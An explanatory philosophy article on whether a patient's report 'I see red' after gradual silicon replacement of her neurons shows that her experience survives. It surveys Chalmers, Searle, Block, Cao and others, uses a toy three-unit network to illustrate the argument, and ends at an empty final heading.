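# Whether the report "I see red" is evidence that experience survives neural replacement

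## The operation, the report and the dispute

Neural replacement is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a conscious person's neurons, a few at a time, with artificial parts that have the same causal role, until no neurons remain. Philosophers use it to ask whether conscious experience depends on the brain's material or only on how its parts interact.

Suppose surgeons have replaced every original cell in a patient's brain over a series of operations. A doctor holds up a red object and asks her what she sees, and she answers "I see red", promptly and apparently sincerely. Before the first operation, everyone in the room would have taken this answer as good evidence that she was experiencing red. Philosophers disagree about whether it is still evidence of that after the replacement.

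### The operation

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, describes the surgery step by step. First, a silicon chip that performs the same local function replaces one neuron. Neurons use electrical signals and chemical ions, while the chip uses digital signals, so the chip needs converters on both sides. Tiny transducers convert input from the neighbouring cells into digital form. The chip computes on that input, and effectors convert the result into exactly the electrical and chemical signals that the neighbouring cells would have received from the original neuron.

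Next the surgeons replace two neighboring neurons. A lone chip has to send all its signals out in biochemical form, but an ordinary digital connection can replace the converters between two neighboring chips. As the replaced region grows, biochemical mechanisms remain only along its edge, where chips meet the remaining neurons. Once every neuron has been replaced, there is no such edge within the brain. Converters still connect the system to the body, so that light reaching the eyes affects it and it can move the mouth that says "I see red".

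Brains contain other cells besides neurons, including the glial cells that surround and support them. Chalmers sets the details aside, but adds that if glial cells play a real part in the processing, the surgeons must replace them too. More generally, anything that affects how the system works must be replaced by an artificial part that takes over its causal role. A part's causal role is how it responds to its inputs and its present state, and what it passes on to other parts.

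### The terms of the question

"Experience" in this literature means what it is like for a subject to see red or feel pain, and "qualia" is the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience. Further definitions tend to add little. The philosopher Ned Block, in a passage reprinted as *The China Brain*, explains qualitative states with Thomas Nagel's phrase "what it is like" and, half in jest, with Louis Armstrong's remark that anyone who has to ask what jazz is will never know. Chalmers defines a "red experience" more usefully, as the kind of colour experience he usually has when he looks at red things, and the same definition works for the patient. Her sentence "I see red" can be a remark about the object in the doctor's hand, which a simple colour detector could get right, or a statement about her own experience. The dispute is about the second meaning.

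A system's functional organization is the pattern of causal dependence among its parts, inputs and outputs. To specify one, Chalmers requires a number of components, a set of possible states for each, and rules of dependence. In symbols, if the components have states s₁ to sₙ, the input is x and the output is y, the rules have the form

sᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t), x(t)) and y(t+1) = g(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t)).

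The functions fᵢ and g specify how each state and the output depend on what came before, but not what the system is made of. A physical system has this organization if we can divide it into n parts whose states actually depend on one another in this way. Neural replacement changes the part in position i but keeps fᵢ the same.

A brain's organization can be described at many levels of detail. Describing it as a system of two hemispheres, for example, is far too coarse to determine what a person will say when shown a red object. Chalmers therefore chooses a grain fine enough to determine a system's behavioural capacities and dispositions, and he thinks the level of individual neurons is probably fine enough. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share their organization at that grain and are in corresponding states at the time. The second condition excludes cases like a sleeping twin,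 who may have the same organization as his waking brother but does not share his experiences.

Chalmers defends the principle of organizational invariance, which holds that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences qualitatively identical to those of that system. If the principle is true, the patient who saw red before the surgery still sees red after it. Chalmers accepts that the principle applies beyond silicon brains, so that a system of water pipes, or the whole population of China, would also be conscious if it had the right organization.

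Introspection is the process by which a person forms judgments about her own current experience. If the patient has an experience, introspection is the step between it and her report. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, pictures introspection as a module near the front of the brain that receives input from the visual cortex at the back. He calls this picture too simple, but it illustrates how having an experience and judging that one has it could be different events in different parts of the brain.

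Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, and naturally possible if the actual laws of nature allow it. Chalmers is willing to grant that a functional isomorph with no experience is logically possible, but he denies that it is naturally possible. He points out that being able to conceive of such a case does not help decide whether it is naturally possible, just as being able to conceive of a world without relativity is no objection to Einstein. The question about the patient is one of natural possibility, since it concerns what would happen to her experience under the actual laws of nature.

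Schwitzgebel doubts that the surgery would work as described, because neural processing relies on low-level mechanisms, such as the diffusion of nitric oxide, that probably only the same chemistry could replicate. Chalmers replies that if silicon cannot do a neuron's job, then no silicon isomorph exists and his principle does not apply to silicon. This reply protects the principle but makes it less informative about any artificial brain that engineers could build.

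### What the two sides claim

One side of the dispute holds that the report supports the survival of experience. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (Özkural, 2018) attributes a similar argument to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. Minsky argued that a simulation functionally equivalent to a brain would claim to be conscious, and he saw no reason to suppose that it was lying. Chalmers comes close to this view. He imagines a switch that passes control back and forth between a circuit of his own neurons and a silicon duplicate. He writes that he would report a constant shade of red throughout, and that although this would prove nothing, "the evidence will be hard to seriously dispute."

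Just before that, however, Chalmers remarks that there is no point in performing the experiment, because everyone knows how it will come out. The opposing argument starts from the same prediction. Schwitzgebel argues, crediting Block with the same argument, that if experience faded during the replacement, the substitutes would still supply perfect copies of whatever inputs introspection normally relies on, and the patient would not notice the change. She would say "I see red" whether or not the experience had survived, so her report cannot show that it did. This argument does not assume that she is lying, which is why Minsky's question does not answer it. Nor does it assume that her experience has gone.

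How much anyone makes of the report depends partly on what they already think experience is, and four positions recur.

Chalmers's own principle, organizational invariance, is that functional organization suffices for experience as a matter of natural law. He leaves open whether experience is anything more than that organization. He calls this position nonreductive functionalism, and it is compatible with some forms of dualism.

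A stronger functionalism identifies experience with a functional state, so seeing red is being in a state with the right causal role. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, describes the simplest version, in which each mental state is a total state of an abstract computing machine and is defined by a table of the machine's transitions. Arnold Zuboff, in *What Is a Mind?*, argues for a related view, the "causal role identity thesis", using his own replacement case. He argues that if gadgets took over the whole brain and kept its causal pattern, the mind would be unaffected. On this kind of functionalism, a patient could not have all of the function and none of the experience. David Cole, quoted in *Function and Phenomenology*, objects that critics who suppose such a system are already supposing that functionalism is false.

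According to the biological view, experience depends on the brain's material or biology, not on functional organization alone. John Searle is its best-known defender, though his version is less restrictive than his reputation suggests. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he denied ever having held that having transistors instead of neurons prevents a computer from being conscious. He held that specific neurobiological processes cause consciousness, and that any other system would need the relevant causal powers to do the same. In a Scientific American article, Searle (1990) allowed that silicon chips might turn out to make a thinking machine. He rejected the inference that a system has a mind because it runs the right program or behaves in the right way. On this view, the patient may well see red, but her report does not show whether her chips have the relevant causal powers.

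Illusionists hold that there are no qualia of the kind philosophers describe, and that people merely judge that there are. Daniel Dennett's *Quining Qualia* attacks the notion and cites Block's joke about jazz as an example of the presumption it opposes, that everybody knows what "qualia" refers to. Searle summarizes Dennett's alternative, with evident disbelief, in a critique that circulates as *John Searle and Daniel Dennett on Consciousness*. In this summary, there are stimuli, dispositions to react, and states between them that discriminate one stimulus from another. A functional isomorph has all of these, so an illusionist can say that the patient has lost nothing and that her report is exactly as accurate as it was before the surgery.

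### Where the thought experiment came from

The replacement case was first used against Searle, in a dispute about meaning. Pylyshyn (1980), in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, a commentary on Searle's argument that running a program is not enough for understanding, imagined chips gradually replacing a person's brain cells, each with the same input and output as the cell before it. If Searle were right, Pylyshyn wrote, the person would go on speaking as before but would stop meaning anything by it, which he found astonishing. Searle replied that he had offered no proof against chips and that the question was empirical. In 1982 Steven Savitt published another short commentary, on a demon who does the work of a Chinese speaker's neurons and on the objection that a program simulating a brain would understand. Cuda (1985), in *Against Neural Chauvinism*, used the case against physicalists who,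 like Searle, reject functionalism. His surgeons replace the neurons of a man called Fred with homunculi, tiny people who call out to one another the states that the missing neurons would have been in. After about a trillion operations, none of the original matter of Fred's brain remains. The roboticist Hans Moravec, by Özkural's account, used gradual replacement to suggest that conscious experience would not change at all. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle used the case to show that behaviour need not match experience, describing a patient who goes blind and protests inwardly while his voice reports a red object. Özkural reads him as maintaining that experience would gradually vanish, but the passage that Chalmers quotes presents this only as something we can imagine. In 1995 Chalmers used gradual replacement to argue for organizational invariance, on the ground that a half-replaced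 subject with fading experience would be implausibly wrong about it. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, regards this as the strongest argument that consciousness does not depend on any particular material, but sets out to raise doubts about it.

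## Why the subject says the same words after replacement

When the doctor holds up the red object, a chain of physical events leads to the patient's answer. It follows from what the surgeons preserve in this chain that she will give the same answer with chips as with neurons. This conclusion doesn't require a theory of experience.

### From the retina to the spoken word

Light from the object enters the eye and stimulates three types of cone cell in the retina, each most sensitive to a different range of wavelengths. A dim light at the wavelength a cone is most sensitive to can produce the same response as a bright light at another wavelength, so colour vision depends on comparing different types of cone. Cells further along in the retina respond to the difference between the long-wavelength and middle-wavelength cones, which is large for a red surface. The optic nerve carries the result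 to the thalamus, deep in the brain, which relays it to the visual cortex at the back of the head. Areas there adjust for the colour of the lighting and sort the surface into a colour category.

Meanwhile, the doctor's question has reached the patient's brain through the ears. Regions in the temporal and frontal lobes select an answer, retrieve the word "red" and its sounds, and prepare a sequence of movements. The motor cortex then sends commands to the brainstem, whose nerves move the muscles of the larynx, tongue and lips to produce the sentence.

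Neuroscientists know much more about the two ends of this chain than about the middle, where the patient judges that she is seeing red. The argument doesn't depend on understanding the middle, but it does require every stage to act on the next by physical means. A dualist who thinks that experience is nonphysical and affects neurons would deny this, and would expect the words to change once that effect was missing.

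### The argument in steps

Suppose the surgeons replace one neuron with a substitute that gives the same outputs as the neuron would for the same inputs and internal state. They start the substitute in the state that corresponds to the neuron's at that moment, and they change nothing else.

At the next moment the substitute sends its neighbours exactly what the neuron would have sent. The neighbours are the same cells in the same states, so they respond as they would have responded to the neuron. The substitute also moves into the state that corresponds to the neuron's next state. Every part of the brain is again in the right state, so the same reasoning applies at each later moment. In the notation of the previous section, if all the states sᵢ(t) correspond and the input x(t) is the same, then the rules fᵢ and g produce corresponding states and the same output y at t+1. By induction, the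 motor nerves receive the same signals at every moment, so the muscles move in the same way and the patient says the same words.

The argument applies to every neuron replaced, from the first to the last. It also extends to conversation, because the doctor hears the same answer and so asks the same next question, which keeps the patient's inputs the same.

After replacement, the patient says the same words she would have said without the operation, which may differ from what she said last year. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, points out that a person's behaviour changes over the years whether or not anyone operates on her. The comparison is therefore between two possible histories, one in which the surgeons replace her neurons and one in which they do not.

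### A network of three units

A very small network makes the argument easy to check. Its two inputs, L and M, stand for the responses of the long-wavelength and middle-wavelength cones. It has three units, with these rules:

- Unit A compares the cones: a(t+1) = L(t) − M(t), or 0 if the difference is negative.
- Unit B builds up evidence over time: b(t+1) = a(t) + ½b(t).
- Unit C selects the word: c(t+1) = 1 if b(t) is at least 6, and 0 otherwise.

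The network says "red" at t+1 if c(t) = 1 and is silent otherwise. All units start at 0, and from step 0 on the doctor shows the network a red object for which L = 9 and M = 5.

| Step | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | silent |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | silent |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | silent |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 | silent |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 1 | silent |
| 5 | 4 | 7.5 | 1 | "red" |

A chip that works differently inside now replaces B. It stores a whole number n, which counts eighths, in a digital register and updates it by the rule n(t+1) = 8a(t) + ½n(t). It divides n by 8 before sending it to C. Over the six steps the register holds 0, 0, 32, 48, 56 and 60, so C receives 0, 0, 4, 6, 7 and 7.5, the same numbers as in the table. C has no other contact with B, so it still switches on at step 4, and the network outputs "red" at step 5. The output could differ only if C received a different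 number or followed a different rule, and the set-up excludes both.

The starting state matters as much as the rule. If the surgeons install the chip at step 3 with its register at 0 instead of 48, the chip takes until step 5 to build up to 6, and the subject says "red" at step 7, two steps late.

Producing the right activity on one occasion is also not enough, because a unit's causal role includes what it would do with inputs it never receives. Imagine a device that ignores its input and plays back a recording of B: 0, 0, 4, 6, 7, 7.5. When the doctor shows the red object, the network says "red" on time. When he shows it a green one, with L = 5 and M = 9, A stays at 0, and the original B would have too. The recording drives C anyway, and the network calls the green object red. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) describes a simulation built around this difference between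 a recording and a working unit. The researchers recorded each neuron in an artificial subject's "brain" while it processed a visual stimulus, then played the signals back into the same neurons. Playback degraded the computation, even though the neurons had originally produced those same signals.

### Matching the words alone

In the argument, the subject says the same words after replacement because the new parts play the same causal roles as the neurons. But we can't infer the same causal roles from the words alone, because systems that work very differently inside can say the same things.

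The extreme case is Blockhead, an imaginary machine named after Block, who devised it in 1981. Pelczar gives an updated version in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. Surgeons remove someone's brain and link the body's nerve endings by radio to a computer with an enormous collection of spreadsheets. At each moment, the computer finds the row of the open sheet whose first column matches the current state of the body's senses. The second column specifies what the muscles should do, and the third specifies which sheet to open next. Whoever wrote the sheets arranged them so that the body behaves, and is disposed to behave, exactly as it would with its original brain.

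Unlike the recording, this machine would call a green object green, answer follow-up questions and say "I see red" at the right moment. But it contains nothing like the comparison in unit A or the build-up of evidence in unit B. Pelczar uses "mainstream functionalism" for the common view that such a machine might have no mind because its internal wiring is wrong. He rejects that view and argues that, as a matter of natural law, the right relation between a brain's inputs and outputs is enough for consciousness. Whether or not he is right, the doctor cannot tell from the patient's words whether the surgeons preserved her functional organization or installed the spreadsheets.

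### What the substitute has to match

In the toy network, one number captures everything a unit does. A neuron does far more, and the argument holds only if the substitute matches all of it in as much detail as matters for behaviour. Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that philosophers have badly underestimated how much the substitute must match. They have tended to think of neurons as passing on all-or-nothing electrical signals, but since about 1980 neuroscientists have found many other activities that matter to how the brain works.

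Replacement must preserve timing, because behaviour has to happen at the right speed and brain processes have to stay in step with each other and with the world. In the toy network, a chip that computed the right number but sent it one step late would only delay the word, but in a network where some unit fired only when two signals arrived together, the same delay could prevent the word.

In the toy network, B affects only C, but a real neuron can affect many of the cells around it. It releases nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through the surrounding tissue and passes through cell membranes. In an exchange with the philosopher Michael Tye that Godfrey-Smith quotes, Block adds neurotransmitters that seep slowly into the fluid between cells, and gap junctions, which are direct openings between neurons that let many kinds of molecule through. A forum post, *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally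 equivalent artificial neurons"*, also lists ephaptic coupling, in which the electric field around one neuron influences others nearby. The substitute's converters have to detect and reproduce every such influence that affects behaviour. The whole neuron may also be the wrong unit to replace, since Cao notes that a single branch of a neuron sometimes sends its own local signals with little or no effect on the rest of the cell.

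Cao proposes counting a unit's changes to its own internal state among its outputs, because they alter how it will respond later. These changes can be slow. After months of practice with red objects, for example, unit B might come to keep 0.6 of its previous total instead of half. If the network is then shown a pinkish object with a cone difference of 3, B approaches 6 under the old rule but never reaches it, so the network outputs nothing. Under the new rule, B passes 6 at step 5 and the network outputs "red". A chip with the old rule fixed into it would have matched the neuron perfectly on the day of the operation but not months later. Cao allows that duplicating a brain for only a few hundred milliseconds might not require learning, though she adds that quicker forms of self-adjustment, such as adaptation to a constant stimulus, may still matter.

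Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, help regulate the connections between neurons, and Cao cites experiments in which astrocytes directly controlled the startle response of fruit flies. Chalmers's instruction to replace glia wherever they matter covers these cells, but the surgeons then have to copy a second kind of cell with its own complicated chemistry.

### Whether anything but a neuron could do it

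Cao uses details like these to argue that what a part has to do limits what it can be made of, and that the more it has to do, the tighter the limit. Evolution has intertwined the brain's signalling with its metabolism, so ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also serves as a signal between them. A substitute must therefore deal with much of the same chemistry. Cao gives the example of a green brain. There is probably no set of materials that looks green and also does everything that brain tissue does, even though colour plays no part in how a brain works.

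A chip without the chemistry would have to compute what the chemistry would have done and instruct its converters accordingly. Cao argues that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation, so simulating enough of them could be physically impossible in the time and space available inside a skull, even if it is possible in theory. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, endorses the argument and adds that blood flow matters too, down to the particular chemicals in the blood. He concludes that anything able to match a neuron's inputs and outputs precisely enough would probably have to be another biological neuron. Fekete likewise finds only a partial correspondence between a network of neurons and a digital computer that simulates it, though this bears less directly on the patient, whose surgeons install a separate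 physical part for each neuron.

Godfrey-Smith, who credits Cao with changing his mind on these questions, objects to the idea of a perfect functional duplicate. In his view, functional similarity comes in degrees. One process may take a millisecond longer, another may involve a few more ions, or an arm may rise a millimetre higher. Any substitute will differ in some way like this from the neuron it replaces, and the differences will accumulate, both inside the patient and in her behaviour, as the surgeons replace more neurons.

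Godfrey-Smith reports Chalmers's argument that a substitute need not match a neuron exactly. Neurons are noisy, so even the original brain would not respond in exactly the same way twice. A substitute that stays within that range of variation does as well as the neuron could reliably have done. Godfrey-Smith replies that this covers only single operations, because neurons change every time they are active, so small departures affect later activity and compound.

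The toy network suggests that both of them could be right, depending on the circuit. The chip's register counts in eighths, which is exact up to step 7. At step 8 the original B would have reached 7.9375, which the register cannot hold, so the chip has to round, and from then on each step can introduce an error of up to 1/16. But B keeps only half of its previous total at each step, so old errors shrink and the overall error never exceeds 1/8. The network still outputs "red". If a unit kept its whole previous total, sixteen such errors in the same direction would add up to 1, which could change the answer for an object close to the threshold.

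Brains probably contain circuits of both sorts. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who observes that living systems keep functioning in the same way despite constant disturbance, much as a tornado keeps its shape while the air in it changes. If so, a patient with good but imperfect substitutes could still give a report as coarse as "I see red" even if her reaction times changed by a few milliseconds. She would say the same words without being an exact functional isomorph of her former self. Godfrey-Smith's conclusion would still stand, because he claims only that once the functions have changed slightly, we can't assume that experience has stayed the same.

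Block is often grouped with other critics of neural replacement, but his position is different. In the exchange with Tye, he says that some of the mechanisms he lists may be difficult or impossible to simulate in real time in a small space, but he accepts Chalmers's scenario for the sake of argument. He has a more serious doubt about what would follow if the scenario were possible. A blog post, *Does consciousness require biology?*, summarizes a 2025 paper in which Block suggests that consciousness may require the biological processes underneath the brain's computations, perhaps the chemical half of its electrochemical signalling. The blogger, like the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, asks what the mechanism would be. If the chemistry affects behaviour only through the firing of neurons, anything else with the same effect on their firing should be able to replace it.

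According to Pelczar, Cao thinks biology matters because it does something for the brain's functioning that nothing else can do, while Block thinks it contributes something besides function. Only Cao's objection threatens the claim that the patient's words stay the same, since it implies that chips will sooner or later disturb the way her brain works, and possibly what she says. On Block's view, the chips could work perfectly and she could say "I see red" with no experience of red at all.

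Even that threat is limited, because ordinary speech does not require a match at the level of ion channels. In a separate post, *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel sees no established reason why ordinary computers could not achieve what he calls broad-brush abilities, such as having a long-term memory or picking out an object's edges from a camera image, since they are fast enough to approximate the brain's analog and parallel processing. An engineer might therefore be able to build a system that talks as the patient does, even if replacing the patient's brain neuron by neuron failed.

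### What Chalmers's reply concedes

Searle suggests that the implants might gradually leave the patient paralysed or otherwise impaired. Chalmers's reply that his principle covers only functional isomorphs also answers this suggestion, because the surgeons would have failed to preserve her functional organization.

Organizational invariance makes no claim about which materials can realize a given organization, so Cao's argument does not refute it, and Cao herself says the two are compatible. But Mogensen notes that the principle would be consistent with a world in which the laws of nature allow only neurons, glia and similar materials to realize the organization that consciousness requires. In such a world, organizational invariance would be true, yet it would not show that the patient with silicon chips still saw red. The proof that her words stay the same would not apply to her either,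 because its first premise would be false.

Chalmers also argues that such practical obstacles do not refute the principle. Even if a skull lacks the room for silicon to do a neuron's work, he says, gradual replacement will still be possible between some pairs of systems, and it would be arbitrary to accept the principle for those pairs and reject it for all others. This seems right, but it supports the principle in general and does not show that silicon chips can gradually replace neurons.

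### What people with real implants report

Surgeons already replace or bypass some stages in the chain from the senses to speech. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about copying very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer properties matter for those capacities than for a whole brain. Present sensory implants do not copy even one stage exactly, and their users notice the difference.

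A cochlear implant bypasses the damaged hair cells of the inner ear and stimulates the auditory nerve directly, through about twenty electrodes. A healthy ear uses around 3,500 inner hair cells to do this. Most users can compare the result only with their memory of normal hearing, which may be decades old. Even so, many describe voices as mechanical or robotic when they first switch the device on. Speech often becomes easier to follow with practice, but melodies usually remain hard to recognize because the implant has too few electrodes to convey pitch well.

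Retinal implants change experience more drastically. The Argus II implant stimulates the retina through 60 electrodes, while a healthy optic nerve has about a million fibres. People with the implant see flashes and blurred patches of light where a sighted person would see an object.

An implant can also skip the eye and stimulate the visual cortex. People then report phosphenes, which are spots of light with no light source.

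All these devices resemble a faulty unit A in the toy network that sends 2 where the original would have sent 4. B then never gets above 4, and the network does not output "red". A report of robotic voices or flashes is informative because the device sends different signals onwards, which can change what the user reports. A patient with perfect substitutes would say "I see red" whatever had happened to her experience. Real implants cannot settle whether her experience would survive, because they change both the signals to the rest of the brain and the experience that people report.

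## Whether the report is still sincere

A report is sincere if it expresses what the speaker believes. When an ordinary person says "I see red", listeners assume that she believes it. The patient says "I see red" because the chips move her mouth as her neurons would have done. Philosophers disagree about what she would believe if her experience faded or disappeared while her words stayed the same.

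### Searle's three variations

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle tells the story from the patient's point of view. A man is slowly going blind because his brain is deteriorating. His doctors plug silicon chips into his visual cortex, and his sight returns. As the deterioration continues, they add more chips until his brain is all silicon. Searle then imagines three ways this could turn out.

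In one of Searle's cases, the man's mental life continues as before. The chips produce his thoughts, experiences, memories and behaviour, so when he says that he sees red, he believes it and it is true. Searle says that nobody can exclude this a priori, but he calls it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon alone could duplicate the causal powers of neurons. He was less certain two years earlier in his Scientific American article, *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990).

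In another variation, the man's conscious experience shrinks while his behaviour stays the same. The doctors hold up a red object and ask him what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going totally blind, but he hears his own voice, out of his control, saying that he sees a red object. Eventually his experience shrinks to nothing, though he still seems fine to everyone around him. To make this easier to accept, Searle suggests that consciousness may depend on particular regions, such as the reticular formation in the brainstem, which could decay while the chips kept reproducing the input-output functions of the whole central nervous system.

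In the remaining variation, the man's mental life instead stays intact, but he gradually loses the ability to act until he is totally paralysed. He hears the doctors say that he is obviously brain dead and that they might as well unplug the system, and he wants to shout that he is still conscious. Searle adds that we don't need chips to imagine this, since Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves, can leave people paralysed but fully conscious.

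Searle concludes that a brain's capacity to cause consciousness is conceptually distinct from its capacity to cause movement. The man whose experience shrinks shows that behaviour is not sufficient for a mind, and the paralysed man shows that it is not necessary. Searle also claims that functional role and causal relations are irrelevant to whether conscious states exist. His cases support this claim much less, because he describes what enters and leaves the nervous system but says little about how the parts in between are organized.

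The report stops being sincere in two ways as the man's experience shrinks. Halfway through, he believes that he is going blind, but he says "I see red." He isn't lying, because he doesn't control what he says, but the words don't express his belief. By the end, he has no belief for them to express. The sentence still means something in English, but on Searle's view that meaning comes from the people who use the language. Searle contrasts his own thirst, which is a real mental state, with the "thirst" of a dry lawn, which is only a figure of speech, and by the end the man "believes" that he sees red only in this figurative sense.

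### No room for a protest

Chalmers argues that the inner protest could not happen if the surgeons preserved the brain's functional organization. Suppose a patient's visual cortex is silicon and the rest of her brain is still biological. If she is amazed to find herself going blind, something in her must support the amazement. Her remaining neurons can't, because the chips send them exactly the signals the old cortex would have sent, so each neuron is in the state it would be in if she were calmly looking at a red object with normal sight. The chips are unlikely to support it either, especially on the view of Searle, who doubts that silicon can support a mental life at all. Chalmers concludes that there is "simply no room in the system for any new beliefs to be formed", or for a wish to cry out.

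In ordinary blindness, the failing visual cortex sends different signals to the rest of the brain, which lead the person to believe she is going blind and to panic. A perfect substitute sends the usual signals, so it would not cause that belief or panic in this way.

Searle's story doesn't clearly require a perfect substitute, though. Suppose the surgeons connect the patient's speech muscles to a separate computer that works out what she would have said if her brain had stayed healthy. The neurons that used to control her speech are still active but no longer control anything. As her sight fails, they can enter whatever states panic consists in, while the computer makes her say that she sees a red object. She would be trapped just as Searle describes, and this wouldn't be physically mysterious, because she would simply be paralyzed while a computer operated her voice.

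This patient would not be a functional isomorph of her former self, so Chalmers's principle would not apply to her. Searle's remark about the input-output functions of the whole nervous system fits her at least as well as it fits a patient whose neurons are replaced one at a time. A doctor can't rule out an inner protest just because a patient's words have stayed the same. The doctor would have good reason to rule it out after learning that the surgeons had preserved the brain's functional organization, provided that Chalmers is right about how beliefs depend on the brain.

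### What the reply assumes

Chalmers says that, unless one is "a dualist of a very strong variety", beliefs must be reflected somewhere in how a system functions, even if they don't affect its behaviour. This is stronger than the common assumption that two people cannot differ in their beliefs without differing physically. The weaker assumption wouldn't rule out the protest, because the patient has changed physically, with chips replacing her neurons. Chalmers needs the further claim that changing the material while preserving the organization could not give her a belief like "I can't see anything".

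He defends this claim by describing the laws that would have to hold if it were false. The same organization would produce the thought "pretty colors!" in neurons and "Alas!" in silicon. He allows that a change from neurons to silicon might just plausibly turn a few experiences from red to blue. But a change from enjoying a basketball game to feeling trapped in a horror film is much larger, and he finds it incredible that nothing in the brain's functioning would reflect it. His argument makes the protest very implausible but doesn't show that it is impossible.

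A dualist could still accept the protest if he held that beliefs belong to a nonphysical mind. Such a mind could discover that its vision was failing and be horrified while every neuron functioned as usual. But he would then have to explain why the horror didn't affect the patient's speech. If he thinks a nonphysical mind normally influences the brain, he should expect her to say something different.

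Searle rejects the assumption for another reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he attributes both cognitive processes and consciousness to special causal powers of the brain, so he would deny that functional organization alone determines what a person believes. He also denies that beliefs and desires are things we postulate to explain behaviour. A thirsty man driving through the desert simply experiences his desire for a cold beer. Searle adds that many beliefs never lead to action, such as his own belief that the sun is 94 million miles away. So he can accept that a person might wish to cry out without the wish affecting their voice.

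This still doesn't explain where the wish comes from. A belief that never affects behaviour may still depend on what the neurons are doing, and Searle holds that brain processes cause mental states. If neurons have a special power to cause beliefs, replacing them might remove some of the patient's beliefs. It doesn't follow that her remaining neurons, behaving exactly as they would have done without the replacement, would start to cause a new belief with the opposite content. Searle would have to say that the missing neurons had contributed to her beliefs in some way that didn't affect how their neighbours behaved. On his biological view, her belief that she sees red is more likely to disappear along with the experience. She would then not be trapped, wishing to say something else, but "I see red" would no longer express a belief.

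### What makes it a belief about seeing red

Whether this quieter outcome is possible depends on what a belief about one's own experience is. On a functional account, it is a state with a certain causal role. Red objects in good light normally cause the belief "I am seeing red". That belief leads the patient to say so when asked, to conclude that she isn't colour-blind, and to be surprised if the doctor calls the object green. Neural replacement preserves this role by definition, so the patient believes whatever she would have believed without the operation. If her experience has faded, her belief is mistaken but her report is still sincere. Mogensen explicitly relies on a functional account of belief in saying that Joe, Chalmers's half-replaced subject, believes his faded experiences are vivid.

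Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, defends a different account of some beliefs about experience. He starts from Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only ever seen in black and white. When she first sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red.

Chalmers distinguishes several concepts that Mary can use to think about the quality of this experience. In her room, she could already think of it as "the quality that red things typically cause in people like me", which identifies it by its relation to red objects. Now she can also think of it as "this quality", meaning whichever one she is attending to. Only a third concept, which Chalmers calls R, captures what she has learned. It represents the quality as the quality it is. The thought "this quality is R" is informative to her,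 just as "this shape is a circle" would be to someone waiting to find out what shape he was about to see.

Chalmers then imagines Inverted Mary, who is physically and functionally just like Mary and lives in the same surroundings. When Mary has a red experience, Inverted Mary has the kind of experience Mary would have on seeing something green. On leaving her room, Inverted Mary says the same words as Mary, but she learns that "this quality is G". The two women have different beliefs although they are functionally identical. Chalmers concludes that the experience partly constitutes the belief. He pictures the concept as having a slot that the experience fills, so if the experience changes, the belief changes too.

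When a person applies such a concept to the experience that fills its slot, Chalmers calls the result a direct phenomenal belief. Such a belief cannot be false, because the experience it describes also gives it its content. But Chalmers says that the belief people usually express as "I am having a red experience" applies a concept they already had, and that beliefs of this kind can almost certainly be wrong. Someone who expects to be burnt, for example, may briefly mistake a cold sensation for a hot one. The patient's belief that she is having a red experience therefore does not establish that she is having one. Chalmers adds that no expression in public language distinctively conveys a direct phenomenal concept, because people learn words for experiences through shared objects and behaviour. So even if the patient has a direct phenomenal belief, it is not the belief she expresses to the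 doctor.

If the patient's experience changed without disappearing, she could be only partly right about it. Chalmers discusses a person who attends to two different colour qualities and mistakes them for the same one. He argues that each of her direct beliefs is correct and that her mistake is to equate the two qualities. Likewise, if the chips gave the patient a green experience, she could have a true direct belief about it while mistakenly classing it with her earlier experiences of red things.

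Losing all experience has a more drastic effect. Chalmers considers Zombie Mary, a physical duplicate of Mary who has no experiences. She has no experience to fill the slot in her concept, so he thinks the concept most likely has no content. Her counterpart of Mary's belief is then either false or empty, and he is not sure that a zombie can have beliefs. He extends this to the general concept of experience, so when Zombie Mary says "I am conscious", she doesn't express what Mary does with the same words.

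This lets Chalmers answer a 1975 argument by Sydney Shoemaker. Shoemaker argued that if a being without experience could form the same beliefs about experience as a conscious person, in the same way, then the conscious person's beliefs would be unjustified. Chalmers replies that such a being could not have the same beliefs, because those beliefs consist partly of experiences, which it would lack.

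Unlike Zombie Mary, the patient had experiences before her surgery, so her concept of red experience might not become empty when they ended. Chalmers tentatively suggests that a stored concept like this gets its content from conscious states that resemble faint ideas of the original experience, from dispositions to have such states, and from dispositions to recognize the experience when it occurs. If so, the patient's concept would probably become empty, because she would no longer have conscious states or dispositions to have them. But the concept might instead keep the content it had when she formed it, as a name can still refer to someone who has died. She would then still believe that she was having a red experience, and her report would be sincere but false.

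The experience-based account also creates a difficulty for Chalmers's use of neural replacement. The blog Vacchablogga points out that if experiences partly constitute judgments about them, then functional organization fixes those judgments only if it also fixes the experiences. Assuming that it fixes the experiences would beg the question, since the replacement argument is supposed to establish this. The blogger proposes a weaker premise, that functional organization fixes a person's judgments about whether her experience has changed over time. This is enough to rule out Searle's inner protest, because "I'm going totally blind" is a judgment that something has changed. The patient's belief that she sees red could still lose its content without her ever believing that anything was wrong.

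### Whether sincerity adds anything to the words

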